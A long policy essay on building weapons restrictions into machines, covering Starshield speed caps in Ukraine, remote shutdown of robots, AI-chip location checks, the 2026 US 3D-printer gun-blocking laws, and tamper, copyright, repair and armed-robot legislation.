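On October 14, 2026, a similar control began disconnecting Ukrainian drones that flew faster than about 160 km/h. The drones used Starshield, the military version of Starlink. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h before rising again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) cites two US officials and a Western official who said the order came from the White House. President Trump was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said only the US military or the president could limit Starshield.

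*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Musk accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian version for lethal attacks, and said this loophole was now closed. SpaceX was thus enforcing a kind of weapons restriction from outside the drone. Boston Dynamics has a similar rule in its terms of sale, but it can't enforce that rule by cutting off a satellite connection, because its robots can walk without one.

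The first speed cap lasted ten days. Meduza's *Starlink speed restrictions remain in place in Ukraine* (2026) cites a European official who said Ukraine still hadn't learned who ordered it or why. In ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026), Ukraine's defence minister says full service had returned. Zoria's *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (2026) reports that the cap was back by November 12. President Zelensky said interceptor drones could no longer fly fast enough to bring down Russia's jet-powered drones, according to Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026). SpaceX told Ukraine that there were no restrictions and blamed a technical issue, but Zelensky did not believe this. Military sources in Myronyshena's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*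 (2026) said the cap covered only Russian-occupied land.

The same speed limit grounded Russian attack drones in February and stopped Ukrainian interceptors in November. Both times it took effect without anyone touching the drones, and the people flying them had no control over it.

### What Boston Dynamics could switch off

Boston Dynamics says it will revoke the licence of any customer who arms its robots, according to Stanley (2022) in *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. Revoking a licence ends the customer's permission to use the software, but that alone doesn't stop the robot.

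After re-flashing, the company can still close accounts, refuse updates and repairs, and decline to issue the joint-control licence. These measures would matter to a business with a $75,000 robot and a maintenance contract, but not to someone planning a single attack, who needs the robot to work for only one more day.

Stopping a robot that the customer already has is harder. An operator can drive Spot from a tablet over a direct wireless link, with no internet connection. A remote shutdown would work only if the command reached the robot and the firmware obeyed it. The vendor could instead issue licences that expire. These would work on a robot that stays offline, but the owner might get around them by turning back the robot's clock or re-flashing it. Boston Dynamics doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it can disable a Spot remotely.

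The company would also need to know that the robot was armed. It would probably find out from a video or a news report, and by then the robot might already have hurt someone.

### The costs of a remote switch

If robots need a server's permission to work, an outage can stop all of them at once. A server that is available 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. Starlink had technical outages in the summer of 2025 that affected Ukrainian combat operations, according to The Insider. A vendor can reduce this risk with a grace period that lets robots keep working for, say, seven days after their last contact. A rescue team could then work for a week without a connection, but a customer whose licence the vendor has just revoked could also keep using its robots offline for up to a week.

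A switch that can stop every robot is also a target for hijackers. A single flaw on DJI's server accidentally gave the owner of one of its vacuums access to thousands of others. Criminals could hold a fleet of factory robots to ransom, and a hostile state could shut down an emergency service's robots during an attack. The vendor would have to protect the switch for as long as the robots last.

Many robots outlast the companies that made them. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its companion robot for children, would stop working because it depended on the company's servers. Embodied later released software that let owners run a replacement server. This helped families, but if a failed maker of robot dogs released similar software, owners would control any weapons restriction that had run on its servers.

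The Starshield dispute shows the political drawback of the switch. A vendor's government may order the vendor to use it for reasons unrelated to safety, and the customer may never find out who gave the order. Police forces and armies have good reason to avoid robots that a foreign government can turn off, and other customers may avoid them too. *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reports that militaries are looking for alternatives because of the limits. A robot vendor would lose customers in the same way, and its restriction would not apply to the robots they bought from a new supplier.

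The drawbacks of a remote kill switch are easiest to justify when the robot already depends on the service and cutting it off rarely affects anyone else. A company that hosts a planning model can refuse a customer who misuses it without putting a kill switch in every robot. Requiring every robot to contact a server before it can walk would create much larger risks and would probably still not stop an owner who can re-flash the machine.

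### Similar proposals for AI chips

Some researchers and US lawmakers want limits built into the chips that train and run large AI models. One idea is a chip that slows down or stops after a set amount of work unless it receives a new signed licence. Another is a chip whose rough location can be verified, so that a government can detect smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips.

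A location check combines attestation with a physical limit. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

Maximum distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km. An owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but no firmware can make it seem closer. The check depends on the private key staying in the chip, since someone with a copy could answer from anywhere.

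AI chips suit this kind of control better than robots do. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a government can tolerate a few that escape the limit, whereas one armed robot can kill someone. Large data centres stay in one place and are hard to hide. The chip also does the work that the government wants to limit, so its owner can't get around the limit the way a robot's owner can with an independent payload.

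However, firmware limits on chips can fail in the same ways as other locks. In 2021, the chip maker Nvidia began selling graphics cards that ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because it wanted to keep them available for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on some cards. By May 2022, a mining company had published software that restored full speed. Nvidia's limit only had to recognise one well-known calculation, which is much easier than recognising a weapon.

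## The 3D-printer laws of 2026

In 2026, New York and California passed laws that would require 3D printers to recognise weapons and refuse to make them. A 3D printer builds solid objects from digital designs, usually by laying down melted plastic in thin layers. People use 3D printers to make toys, replacement parts, prosthetic limbs and occasionally guns. The laws don't cover robots, but they are probably the closest legal test so far of a weapons restriction in a general-purpose machine.

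The laws are meant to stop ghost guns, which are homemade firearms that lack easily traceable serial numbers. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers*, reports that investigators submitted about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to US federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023. It is unclear how many were made with 3D printers. Some printers now cost a few hundred dollars, and a trade association estimates that there are more than 3 million worldwide.

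### New York's ban on printers without a gun block

New York's governor signed its law on May 27, 2026, as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). It will ban the sale or delivery of any 3D printer that lacks "blocking technology". The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines this as hardware, software or firmware "capable of ensuring" that the printer will not start a job until an algorithm has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers (US law generally treats the frame or receiver as the gun itself) and devices that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The law's definition of a 3D printer also includes machines that carve objects from a digital design, such as computer-controlled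 mills.

Under this definition, a printer must refuse every file that the algorithm has not cleared, even if the file looks nothing like a gun. If the algorithm ran on the manufacturer's server and the server went down, the printer could not print.

The law does not specify how the algorithm should work or how often it may be wrong. It leaves this to a working group of experts in fields such as 3D printing, AI, digital security and firearms regulation. State agencies and the State University of New York had to convene the group within 90 days, and it has a year to recommend performance standards and safeguards "to reduce the risk of circumvention". If the group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not write any rules until the group decides otherwise. The sales ban starts only after the state has written the rules, so it could be delayed indefinitely.

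The law also authorises, but does not require, the state's criminal justice division to build a library of gun files, including scans of seized guns. Printer makers and software developers could use the library to improve their algorithms but could not publish its contents.

The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the sales ban and its only exemption. A buyer with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence may get a printer without the block after the attorney general checks the licences and approves the purchase in writing. Universities, factories and sellers of used printers get no exemption. People may keep the printers they already own.

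The law sets a civil penalty of $5,000 for each "qualified product" that a "gun industry member" sells unlawfully. The New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026) defines a gun industry member as a business that deals in guns, ammunition, gun parts, accessories or gun-making files. A qualified product is a gun, ammunition, a component or such a file. Neither definition mentions printers, so the penalty may not apply to an ordinary printer maker. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the sales and recover the proceeds, and anyone who suffered damage from a violation could sue.

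The printer sections do not penalise an owner who disables the block. But the same act makes it a felony to manufacture a ghost gun and, with some exceptions, a misdemeanour to give gun-making files to someone without both licences.

### California waits for a standard

California's governor approved a similar law, AB 2047, on September 26, 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards. Starting no later than July 2027, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking 3D printers from making guns. The ban goes ahead only if such a standard exists and shows that blocking is technologically feasible. The department would then write its own requirements, which may differ from ASTM's.

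| Step | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Technical groundwork | Working group reports within a year of convening | ASTM publishes a standard, if it chooses to |
| State rules | Within 9 months of the report | Within 24 months of finding a suitable standard |
| Sales ban | One year after the rules | One year after the rules |
| Latest start if every deadline is met | Late May 2029 | Mid-2032 |
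| If the groundwork fails | Ban waits until the working group finds blocking feasible | Department may stop checking after July 1, 2029 |

ASTM had not written the standard when the law passed (Morales, 2026, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*), and the law cannot make it write one. ASTM's committees usually include engineers from the affected industry, so printer makers may have some influence over whether the ban ever takes effect.

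Earlier drafts were much stricter towards owners. The version the Assembly passed made it a misdemeanour to disable or circumvent the block, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that the offence required an intent to manufacture firearms, and that the Senate later removed the offence. The enacted text doesn't mention disabling the block, so an owner who re-flashes a printer does not violate AB 2047, though they may break other laws by bypassing a digital lock or using the printer to make a gun.

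The provisions on open-source software changed too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed the bill, reported in June that the draft let owners use open-source programs with their printers only if the programs included compliant blocking software. EFF also noted that the draft, which originally required the algorithm to stop a technically skilled user from evading it, had been weakened to require only that it "substantially reduce the likelihood of foreseeable circumvention attempts". The enacted text contains neither standard and has no provision on open-source firmware. Once the ban starts, a company could not sell a printer whose open-source firmware lacks the block, but a customer could install that firmware after buying a printer.

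The state also loosened its checks on manufacturers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes a June draft that would have banned any printer not on a state list of models whose makers had attested to the block. The enacted law allows but doesn't require the department to ask manufacturers to certify their own printers, and it sets no penalty for unlawful sales.

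Owners of existing printers don't have to change them, but they may not be able to sell them legally. The enacted text forbids anyone to sell an unblocked printer after the start date and, unlike an earlier draft, has no exception for used machines. Read literally, it would apply to somebody selling an old printer at a garage sale in 2032. The department may add exceptions and would probably add one for such sales.

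The text itself exempts only printers "used exclusively" to make props for the entertainment industry. A seller would have trouble verifying exclusive use, since a studio's printer can make a real gun part as easily as a fake one.

### Washington and the skilled user

The Washington State Legislature considered the strictest requirement but did not pass it. *House Bill 2321* (2026) would have required printers sold after July 1, 2027 to have blocking features that reject gun files "with a high degree of reliability" and that "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat. A company that sold a printer without these features would have committed a felony and faced a fine of up to $15,000.

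The bill offered manufacturers three designs. They could put the detection algorithm in the printer's firmware. They could make the printer accept instructions only from one preparation program that contained the algorithm. Or they could let the printer accept instructions from several approved programs, each authenticated by a digital watermark or something similar.

All three designs depend on the printer's firmware, which checks the object's shape in the first and the source of the instructions in the other two. An owner who can re-flash the printer can remove either check. To satisfy the bill, a manufacturer would probably have needed secure boot, closed debug ports and motors that work only with the original controller. Skilled owners broke most console makers' locks within a few years, so a literal reading of the bill might have banned almost every printer on the market.

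The bill was more lenient about detection. An algorithm did not need a perfect success rate, as long as it could detect files from a database of popular gun designs and look for modified versions of them. A printer that missed some guns could therefore have complied, but not if a skilled owner could switch the check off.

BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill as dead on March 12. Twelve days later, the governor signed a different bill, HB 2320, according to Everytown's *Washington Governor Signs Landmark Bill to Address Threat of 3D-Printed Ghost Guns* (2026). The Seattle Medium's *Governor Ferguson Signs Gun Bill* reports that HB 2320 prohibits unlawful gun-making with 3D printers or computer-controlled mills and restricts the distribution of gun-making files. The law applies to people and does not require printers to block anything.

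### How a printer could recognise a gun part

A 3D print starts as a digital model, often a file that lists thousands of small triangles covering the object's surface. A program called a slicer cuts the model into thin layers and converts them into G-code, a list of simple movements for the printer. An invented line of G-code might look like this:

```
G1 X50 Y20 E3
```

This line tells the printer to move its nozzle to a point 50 mm along one axis and 20 mm along the other while feeding in 3 mm of plastic. EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) explains that a print may need millions of such lines, and that the printer follows them without any information about the whole object.

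The model is much easier to inspect than the G-code, but many owners run the slicer on their own computer and send the printer only the G-code. A detector inside the printer would have to rebuild the shape from the movement commands before printing began. Many cheap printers have only a small processor, so this would probably be slow or require better hardware.

The simplest detector would compare the file's hash with the hashes of known gun files. It would almost never stop a harmless print, but it would miss a gun file after even a trivial change. A more flexible detector would compare shapes. It could describe each object by a list of measurements that stay the same when the object is rotated, and then calculate how far the new object is from each gun part in a library:

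Block the print if distance to the nearest gun part < threshold

Raising the threshold catches more altered gun parts but also blocks more harmless objects. When a gun part and a household object have nearly the same shape, no threshold blocks the gun part without also blocking the household object.

A representative of Physna, which develops such software, told Lieb that geometric search is "mature" and "ready to be applied to this problem". It may well be mature, but it may not be ready for this problem. Companies can use it to find duplicate parts in their own catalogues, where nobody is trying to disguise the parts, whereas people making guns would have a reason to disguise theirs.

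3D Printing Journal's *Six levels of 3D printer security against 3D-printed guns* considers more ambitious methods. Software could simulate whether the finished object would withstand the forces in a gun, but this would slow every print and also flag strong machine parts. A neural network trained on guns and ordinary designs might recognise what a part is for even if somebody has distorted it, split it or hidden it in a larger object, but this is still only theoretical.

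A printer's owner can disguise a gun part by simple means. Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* gives the example of a model elephant with a gun component attached to its side, which the owner cuts off after printing. Splitting a part into pieces is even harder to detect because each piece may look harmless. A detector would have to save earlier prints and test whether they fit together. With 200 saved prints, it would have 19,900 pairs to test (200 × 199 / 2), and an owner could print the pieces on two different machines. Even an undisguised printed gun is usually assembled from separate parts. In Make:'s *Now lawmakers will have to develop their own solution*, Kerry Stevenson complains that some legislators imagine a complete working gun coming out of the printer.

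Harmless objects can also be mistaken for gun parts. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that some pipes look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble an auto sear, a small part that can turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. As with weapon detectors on robots, most alarms would be false unless the error rate were tiny, because very few prints are gun parts.

Lieb reports no measured error rates for either Physna's claim or the critics' objections. New York's and California's laws don't set a maximum error rate, and Washington's "high degree of reliability" had no number attached. New York's working group could produce useful figures by testing detectors on known gun files, altered versions of those files, and a large collection of ordinary designs. Without such a test, it would be hard to judge feasibility.

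### Stopping the casual gun maker

Supporters argue that printers let children and people with criminal convictions get guns without a background check. Eleven states already ban 3D-printed guns in general, and six more require serial numbers, according to the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety. But police can rarely tell what somebody is printing at home, so a block in the printer itself would make these bans harder to ignore.

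The best argument for these laws is that small obstacles change behaviour. Farrar writes in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that proponents are betting that the added friction will discourage most would-be gun makers. A teenager who downloads a popular gun file and finds that the printer blocks it may not know how to alter the file, and may lose interest. On this view, a block that any engineer could defeat might still prevent some shootings.

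DJI's geofence seems to support this, since it probably worked best on pilots who lacked the skill or motivation to remove it. But many of those pilots didn't know they were doing anything wrong. Someone printing a gun part usually knows what it is, so blocking the print is less likely to change their mind.

Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the association supports the New York and California legislation but that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere. The National Rifle Association objects that such measures restrict only people who follow the law.

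Supporters can fairly answer Decker that a law may be worthwhile even if it stops only some gun makers, but it may stop fewer over time. Once someone shares a modified design that gets past the detector, a casual maker can download that instead of the original, with no more skill than before. The state could add the new design to its library, but Washington's bill required a minimum of only one update a year, and people can share a new file on an online forum in an afternoon.

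Other critics would rather punish the person than restrict the machine, and Washington ended up with a law that does this. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes the objection that nobody makes lathes "phone home before turning metal". Supporters of restricting printers might answer that punishment comes only after someone has made the gun, and perhaps fired it.

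### Privacy, locked printers and replacement firmware

A printer has to check every design to find the few that are guns. If the check runs on a company's server, the company receives everything its customers print, including unreleased products. EFF also fears that governments and companies will extend the list of forbidden shapes to copyrighted objects or political symbols. Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* adds that the law requires some manufacturers to work offline because their designs are sensitive.

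The best reply is that neither enacted law requires anyone to upload or store designs. The check could run on the printer or the owner's computer, but it would then be easier to evade. An owner with a private copy of the detector could keep altering a design until the detector accepted it, and nobody else would know. A company running the check on its server could notice the repeated attempts and update the detector at once. Legislators may therefore have to choose between a check that protects privacy and one that is harder to evade.

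Critics also worry that manufacturers will use the law to justify locking customers into their own software. The single-program design in Washington's bill would have required this lock-in. The bill's third design would have let a printer accept several approved slicers, but a hobbyist who changed one would probably have lost the approval, since the change might have removed the gun check.

The most serious technical objection is that people can replace a printer's firmware. *Why Proposed “Blocking Technologies” for 3D Printers Are a Terrible Idea* points out that people can build every stage of the process, from the design program to the printer, out of common parts and open-source software. A basic printer has a few motors and a heater and doesn't have to balance, so replacing its controller is more like replacing a hobby drone's autopilot than rewiring a robot dog.

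Marlin, a popular open-source printer firmware, is licensed under GPLv3, so a company that sold a household printer running it would have to let buyers install a version without the block.

Supporters' best answer is again that most people never re-flash a printer. That is true of printer owners in general, but it is less likely to be true of the few who want a gun and whose printer has just blocked them from making one, especially if they can find a video explaining how to re-flash it.

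The laws could still affect printers far beyond the two states. Farrar expects manufacturers to add the block for all markets because New York and California are so large. EFF sees the same outcome as a danger, and expects it because maintaining two versions of the software and two stocks of printers costs money. If a large state required a weapons restriction on robots, manufacturers might similarly add it to robots sold elsewhere.

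### Why a robot is harder to regulate than a printer

A robot law modelled on New York's would forbid a robot to move until an algorithm had ruled out a weapon. For a printer, the algorithm evaluates the design file, which describes the whole object and is needed to print it. A robot dog has no equivalent file, because its commands to walk and turn don't depend on what it is carrying. Payload registration isn't equivalent either, because an owner can misdescribe the payload.

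Someone who wants a printed gun part must also use a printer to make it, whereas an independent payload does harm without relying on the robot's firmware. A robot that plans from written requests is somewhat more like a printer, but its owner can leave the task's purpose out of the request or drive the robot by hand.

Printers are easier to restrict than robots for other reasons too. A print often takes hours, so a one-minute check adds little delay, while a walking robot can't wait that long. A false alarm on a printer usually stops somebody from making a wall hook or a spare part, but one on a robot could halt a rescue.

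Some of the legal mechanisms would work fairly well for robots. A state could ban sales of unrestricted robots, ask manufacturers to certify their models and exempt licensed buyers. It would then face some of the same problems. Robots already in use would stay unrestricted, and exempted buyers would need unrestricted firmware, which might leak. In New York, the unrestricted printer firmware would go to gunsmiths, while unrestricted robot firmware would probably go to armies and police forces.

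New York's feasibility clause may be the most useful part to copy, because it delays the ban until there is evidence that the technology works. If the working group decides that printers can't reliably recognise guns from complete design files, a robot that has no such file is unlikely to do better. Even if the group decides that printers can, the question would remain open for robots, because their makers would still have to find something to inspect in place of a design file.

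## Laws on tampering, repair and armed robots

Neither of the new printer laws punishes an owner for disabling the feature that blocks gun printing. Other laws apply to owners, some of them regardless of what software a machine is running. Lawmakers can require manufacturers to protect a product's software, limit the changes an owner may make, or ban armed robots directly. The first two approaches sometimes conflict, because a legally required software lock may prevent a repair that another law protects.

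### Whom the tamper rules keep out

US drone law contains the clearest legal duty to make it harder for owners to tamper with their own machines. The FAA's Remote ID rule of 2021 requires most new drones to broadcast their identity and position, along with the pilot's location. The manufacturer must design the drone so that it "reduces the ability of a person to tamper" with this function. "A person" includes the owner, who usually has the strongest reason to switch the broadcast off. The drone must also test its broadcast equipment before take-off and stay on the ground if the test fails, so federal law already requires one firmware restriction on a flying robot.

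Because the rule uses the word "reduces", manufacturers don't have to build an unbreakable lock. The rule doesn't name a technique either. Instead, the FAA accepts industry standards, and in August 2022 it accepted F3586-22 from ASTM International, the organisation whose printer standard California is waiting for. ArduPilot's open-source firmware for Remote ID transmitters offers one way to comply. Its strictest setting permanently alters the transmitter's chip to accept only signed updates. Anyone can still edit the source code, but the owner can't install the edited version on that transmitter.

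Hobbyists who build their own drones don't have to meet these design rules, but they must attach a broadcast module or fly in approved areas.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 20, 2027, also covers ground robots. Safety-critical software must be "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption", and the machine must keep evidence of any changes to it, legitimate or not. Control systems must also withstand foreseeable malicious attempts "from third parties", which suggests that the drafters were mainly thinking of outsiders. But the evidence could also show that an owner had altered the software before an accident. A business that substantially modifies a machine for its own use takes on a manufacturer's duties, but a private person who does so does not.

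The regulation protects safety-critical software, which is the software a machine needs to meet its health and safety requirements. A limit on how hard a humanoid can push would probably count, but a weapons rule might not, because the requirements don't specifically mention customers who arm a civilian machine.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. Mayoral-Vilches explains that manufacturers have had to report certain attacks since September 11, 2026, and that most of their other duties start on December 11, 2027. These duties largely require manufacturers to follow processes, such as assessing risks and shipping updates, rather than sell products without flaws.

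The act also requires manufacturers to protect programs against changes "not authorised by the user". An owner who re-flashes a robot has authorised the change, so this requirement does not oblige the manufacturer to stop them. The reporting duty is similarly limited, because it applies when a malicious actor has exploited a flaw without the permission of the system's owner. If 10,000 people used a published method to unlock their own robots, the manufacturer might not have to report it.

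The act may still lead manufacturers to lock owners out of their robots' firmware. An intruder could use the open firmware storage that Huang and colleagues found in the Go2, so a manufacturer selling such a robot in Europe after 2027 would have a strong legal reason to close it. The cheapest fix is secure boot that runs only firmware signed with the manufacturer's key. A manufacturer could let each owner add a key, but the act doesn't seem to require it.

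### The router dispute of 2015 and 2016

US radio regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2014, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted security rules for equipment that uses the 5 GHz Wi-Fi band, where some transmitters had interfered with the radars that warn airports of dangerous winds. The rules required manufacturers to prevent third parties from reprogramming a device to transmit outside its approved limits.

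The FCC was concerned with a few radio settings, such as frequency and power. But in guidance issued in March 2015, it asked manufacturers to explain how they protected their devices against third-party firmware, and gave DD-WRT as an example. DD-WRT is open-source router firmware that people install to add features or keep an old model working safely. Its users and a large group of network engineers protested. The engineers pointed out that open firmware often fixed security flaws after a manufacturer had stopped issuing updates.

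The FCC removed the reference to DD-WRT that November and said it had not meant to ban open-source firmware. But in early 2016 TP-Link, a large Chinese router maker, told customers that the FCC's rules required it to block such firmware. Locking the whole router was simpler than locking only the radio, but TP-Link's competitor Linksys stored the radio limits separately on some models so that owners could still replace everything else.

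In August 2016, TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 in a settlement with the FCC because customers could set some of its routers to exceed US power limits. TP-Link had locked out third-party firmware in response to an FCC rule, and the settlement also committed the company to work with open-source developers and chip makers on ways to allow it.

A law that required weapons restrictions in robots could easily have the same effect. The Linksys approach might work for limits on a robot's speed or force, because the maker can store those few numbers in the motor controllers and leave the main computer open. It would work less well for a weapon detector, which would need data from the cameras, joints and payload port, and the ability to stop the robot. The maker would therefore have to lock much more of the software.

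### Unlocking a robot under copyright law

Owners who break a robot's firmware lock in the United States may violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Section 1201 forbids bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to an owner who defeats a robot's secure boot, even if they never copy the firmware for anyone else.

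Section 1201 probably doesn't cover every firmware lock. In 2004, a federal appeals court ruled against the printer maker Lexmark, which had tried to use the section to stop another company from selling chips for toner cartridges. One reason was that anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could read the program inside it, so the lock did not really control access. The same reasoning might apply to a robot that rejects altered firmware but leaves the original readable.

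Every three years, the Librarian of Congress exempts some uses from the ban. The current exemptions took effect in October 2024 and last until October 2027. They include these:

| Device | What the owner may break the lock for |
|---|---|
| Phone, tablet or router | Running other lawful software |
| Car, boat or tractor | Diagnosis, repair and lawful modification |
| Other consumer devices | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair |
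| Commercial kitchen equipment | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair |
| 3D printer | Using other companies' printing materials |
| Lawfully acquired devices in general | Good-faith security research |

No exemption mentions robots. A $1,600 robot dog may well count as a consumer device, and if so, its owner can break the lock to repair it. But repair means restoring the device to its original specifications, with any changes the maker has authorised, so deleting a weapons rule would not qualify. A factory that owns a $75,000 Spot doesn't seem to have even the repair exemption, since the Copyright Office declined in 2024 to recommend a broad one for industrial equipment.

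These exemptions protect the person who breaks the lock, but the act separately forbids making and distributing tools for breaking locks. The ban on tools matters more to a weapons restriction, because a casual buyer usually depends on a tool someone else has published. Enforcement has had mixed results. Sony sued George Hotz in January 2011 for publishing the PlayStation 3 key, and he agreed in a settlement that April not to do it again, but by then other people had copied the key widely online. CopterSafe sold its DJI bypasses from Russia, where a US court had little power to stop the sales.

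The act's criminal penalties, up to five years in prison for a first offence, apply only to people who break the law wilfully and for financial gain. The threat might deter a shop that unlocks robots for money, but it would hardly deter somebody who plans to shoot a person with one, because that crime already carries a much longer sentence.

### Repair laws and paired parts

Oregon's 2024 repair law was the first in the US to restrict parts pairing, in which a manufacturer's software prevents a product from working properly with parts the company hasn't approved. The law covers electronic products that people generally use at home. Manufacturers may not use pairing to disable a working replacement part, reduce the product's performance, or show misleading warnings about the part. Colorado and Washington have since passed similar restrictions. Oregon's law exempts game consoles, which have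 the best-developed locks for restricting owners.

If a vendor pairs the motors of a household robot dog with its main computer, Oregon's law might not allow the vendor to make the robot reject a good second-hand motor. The law would be less help to an owner who wanted to connect the motors to a home-made controller, because that changes the product instead of repairing it. A vendor could probably keep the lock and still allow repairs with second-hand parts by letting its robots accept any genuine motor without the company's approval, while the motors still rejected unapproved computers.

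The EU's repair directive, which took effect in member states on July 31, 2026, forbids manufacturers from using software to obstruct repairs unless they have a legitimate reason. It covers only listed products, such as washing machines and phones, and robot dogs are not on the list.

A state that wanted weapons locks could write an exception for them into its repair law. Colorado made a similar exception for farm machinery in 2023. Manufacturers must give farmers the parts, software and tools for repairs, but the law doesn't allow farmers to disable safety warnings permanently or break emissions rules. But the tools needed for repair can often be used for tampering too. Someone who can reinstall the firmware after replacing a circuit board may need little more to install an altered version, unless the robot also checks signatures.

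GPLv3 would conflict more directly with a law that required makers to block modified software, because it requires the maker of a household robot that runs GPLv3 code to give owners the means to install modified versions. The maker would probably replace the code.

### Half a million modified diesel trucks

Nobody seems to have measured how many owners would remove a legally required restriction from a robot. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has measured how many diesel pickup trucks had their emissions controls removed, though the owners of those trucks did not want to hurt anyone.

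These trucks have filters and catalysts that clean the exhaust, and the engine's computer can cut the power if they stop working. People who want to remove them usually also re-flash the computer, using software the trade calls a delete tune. They may want more power or better fuel economy, or to avoid an expensive repair. The Clean Air Act forbids removing the equipment and selling products for that purpose.

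In November 2020, the EPA's enforcement staff estimated that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade, roughly 15% of the trucks originally certified with them. The staff based the estimate on evidence from civil investigations of companies that made or sold the removal products. The figure could be too low because it depends on which companies the agency had investigated, or somewhat too high if some customers never installed what they bought.

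A minority of owners undid much of the rule's benefit. The EPA calculated that their trucks would emit about 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes, roughly what 9 million additional pickups with working controls would emit.

If owners removed a weapons restriction at the same rate, 15,000 of every 100,000 robots would run without it. Almost none of those owners would want a weapon, but their purchases would fund good removal tools, which the few who did could also buy. The rate for robots might be much lower, because exhaust controls cost truck owners money, while a weapons restriction that never interfered with normal use would not. But a detector with frequent false alarms would raise the rate.

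The EPA concentrated on the sellers. It made these products a national enforcement priority from 2020 to 2023 and concluded more than 170 civil cases in those years, with about $55 million in penalties. Because one shop may supply thousands of trucks, pursuing sellers is far more efficient than inspecting individual trucks. The government had less success with eBay, which the Justice Department sued in 2023 over more than 343,000 such products allegedly sold through its site. A judge dismissed the case a year later, partly because US law protects websites from liability for what their users post.

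The federal government has also become less willing to enforce the rule. In August 2025, after complaints from farmers and truck drivers, the EPA asked manufacturers to change software that slowed trucks to a crawl when they ran out of exhaust fluid. In January 2026, the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostics, though civil enforcement would continue. Unlike DJI's geofence, the exhaust controls were backed by federal law, but complaints from legitimate users still helped loosen them.

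### Banning the armed machine

A law can also forbid people to arm a robot, whatever its firmware allows. Since 2018, US law has prohibited anyone from operating a drone that is "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without the FAA's permission. Dangerous weapons include almost anything that can readily kill or seriously injure someone. Each violation carries a civil fine of up to $25,000, before adjustment for inflation. The ban doesn't apply to ground robots.

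Massachusetts has come closest to a law covering armed robots. *Bill H.5444* would make it a crime to knowingly build, sell, give away, keep or use a robot "equipped or mounted with a weapon", or to convert an ordinary robot into one. A first offence would bring 18 months to five years in custody, and a fourth up to 15 years. The bill would also ban using any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime or to criminally harass or physically restrain someone, and victims could sue.

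None of this depends on the robot's software. An independent payload is still a weapon mounted on a robot, even if the firmware cannot detect it. A prosecutor would have to prove that the machine was a robotic device, that the thing on it was a weapon, and that the defendant knew, but not that the robot had detected the weapon. Much of the proof could come from the seized robot or from a video that its owner posted.

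The bill's definition of a weapon will cause some arguments. It covers devices "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury". The American company Throwflame sells a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back and advertises it for jobs such as clearing snow and controlling wildfires, so its lawyers could say that it is a tool. A kitchen knife taped to a robot's arm raises the same problem, as does a humanoid that punches people, though the separate ban on threats and harassment might apply. The bill also doesn't mention gun mounts sold on their own.

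The bill wouldn't require manufacturers to add any restriction to their robots, but it would let the attorney general allow people to arm robots solely to develop or test technology that detects or prevents unauthorised weaponisation. Engineers would need such a waiver to test, for example, whether a robot's motion sensors can recognise gunfire.

Massachusetts lawmakers have filed similar bills in every session since 2017, according to Athol Daily News (2026). The Massachusetts House of Representatives passed this one by 155 votes to 1 on May 20, 2026, according to its *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). The Massachusetts Senate instead added a ban on armed robots to a large spending package on July 23 and sent the package back to the House, according to its *Economic Development Bill* (2026). The Senate's *2025–2026 Session in Review Highlights* (2026)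 still listed the package as "In Final Deliberations" in August, and there has been no clear public sign since then that the ban became law.

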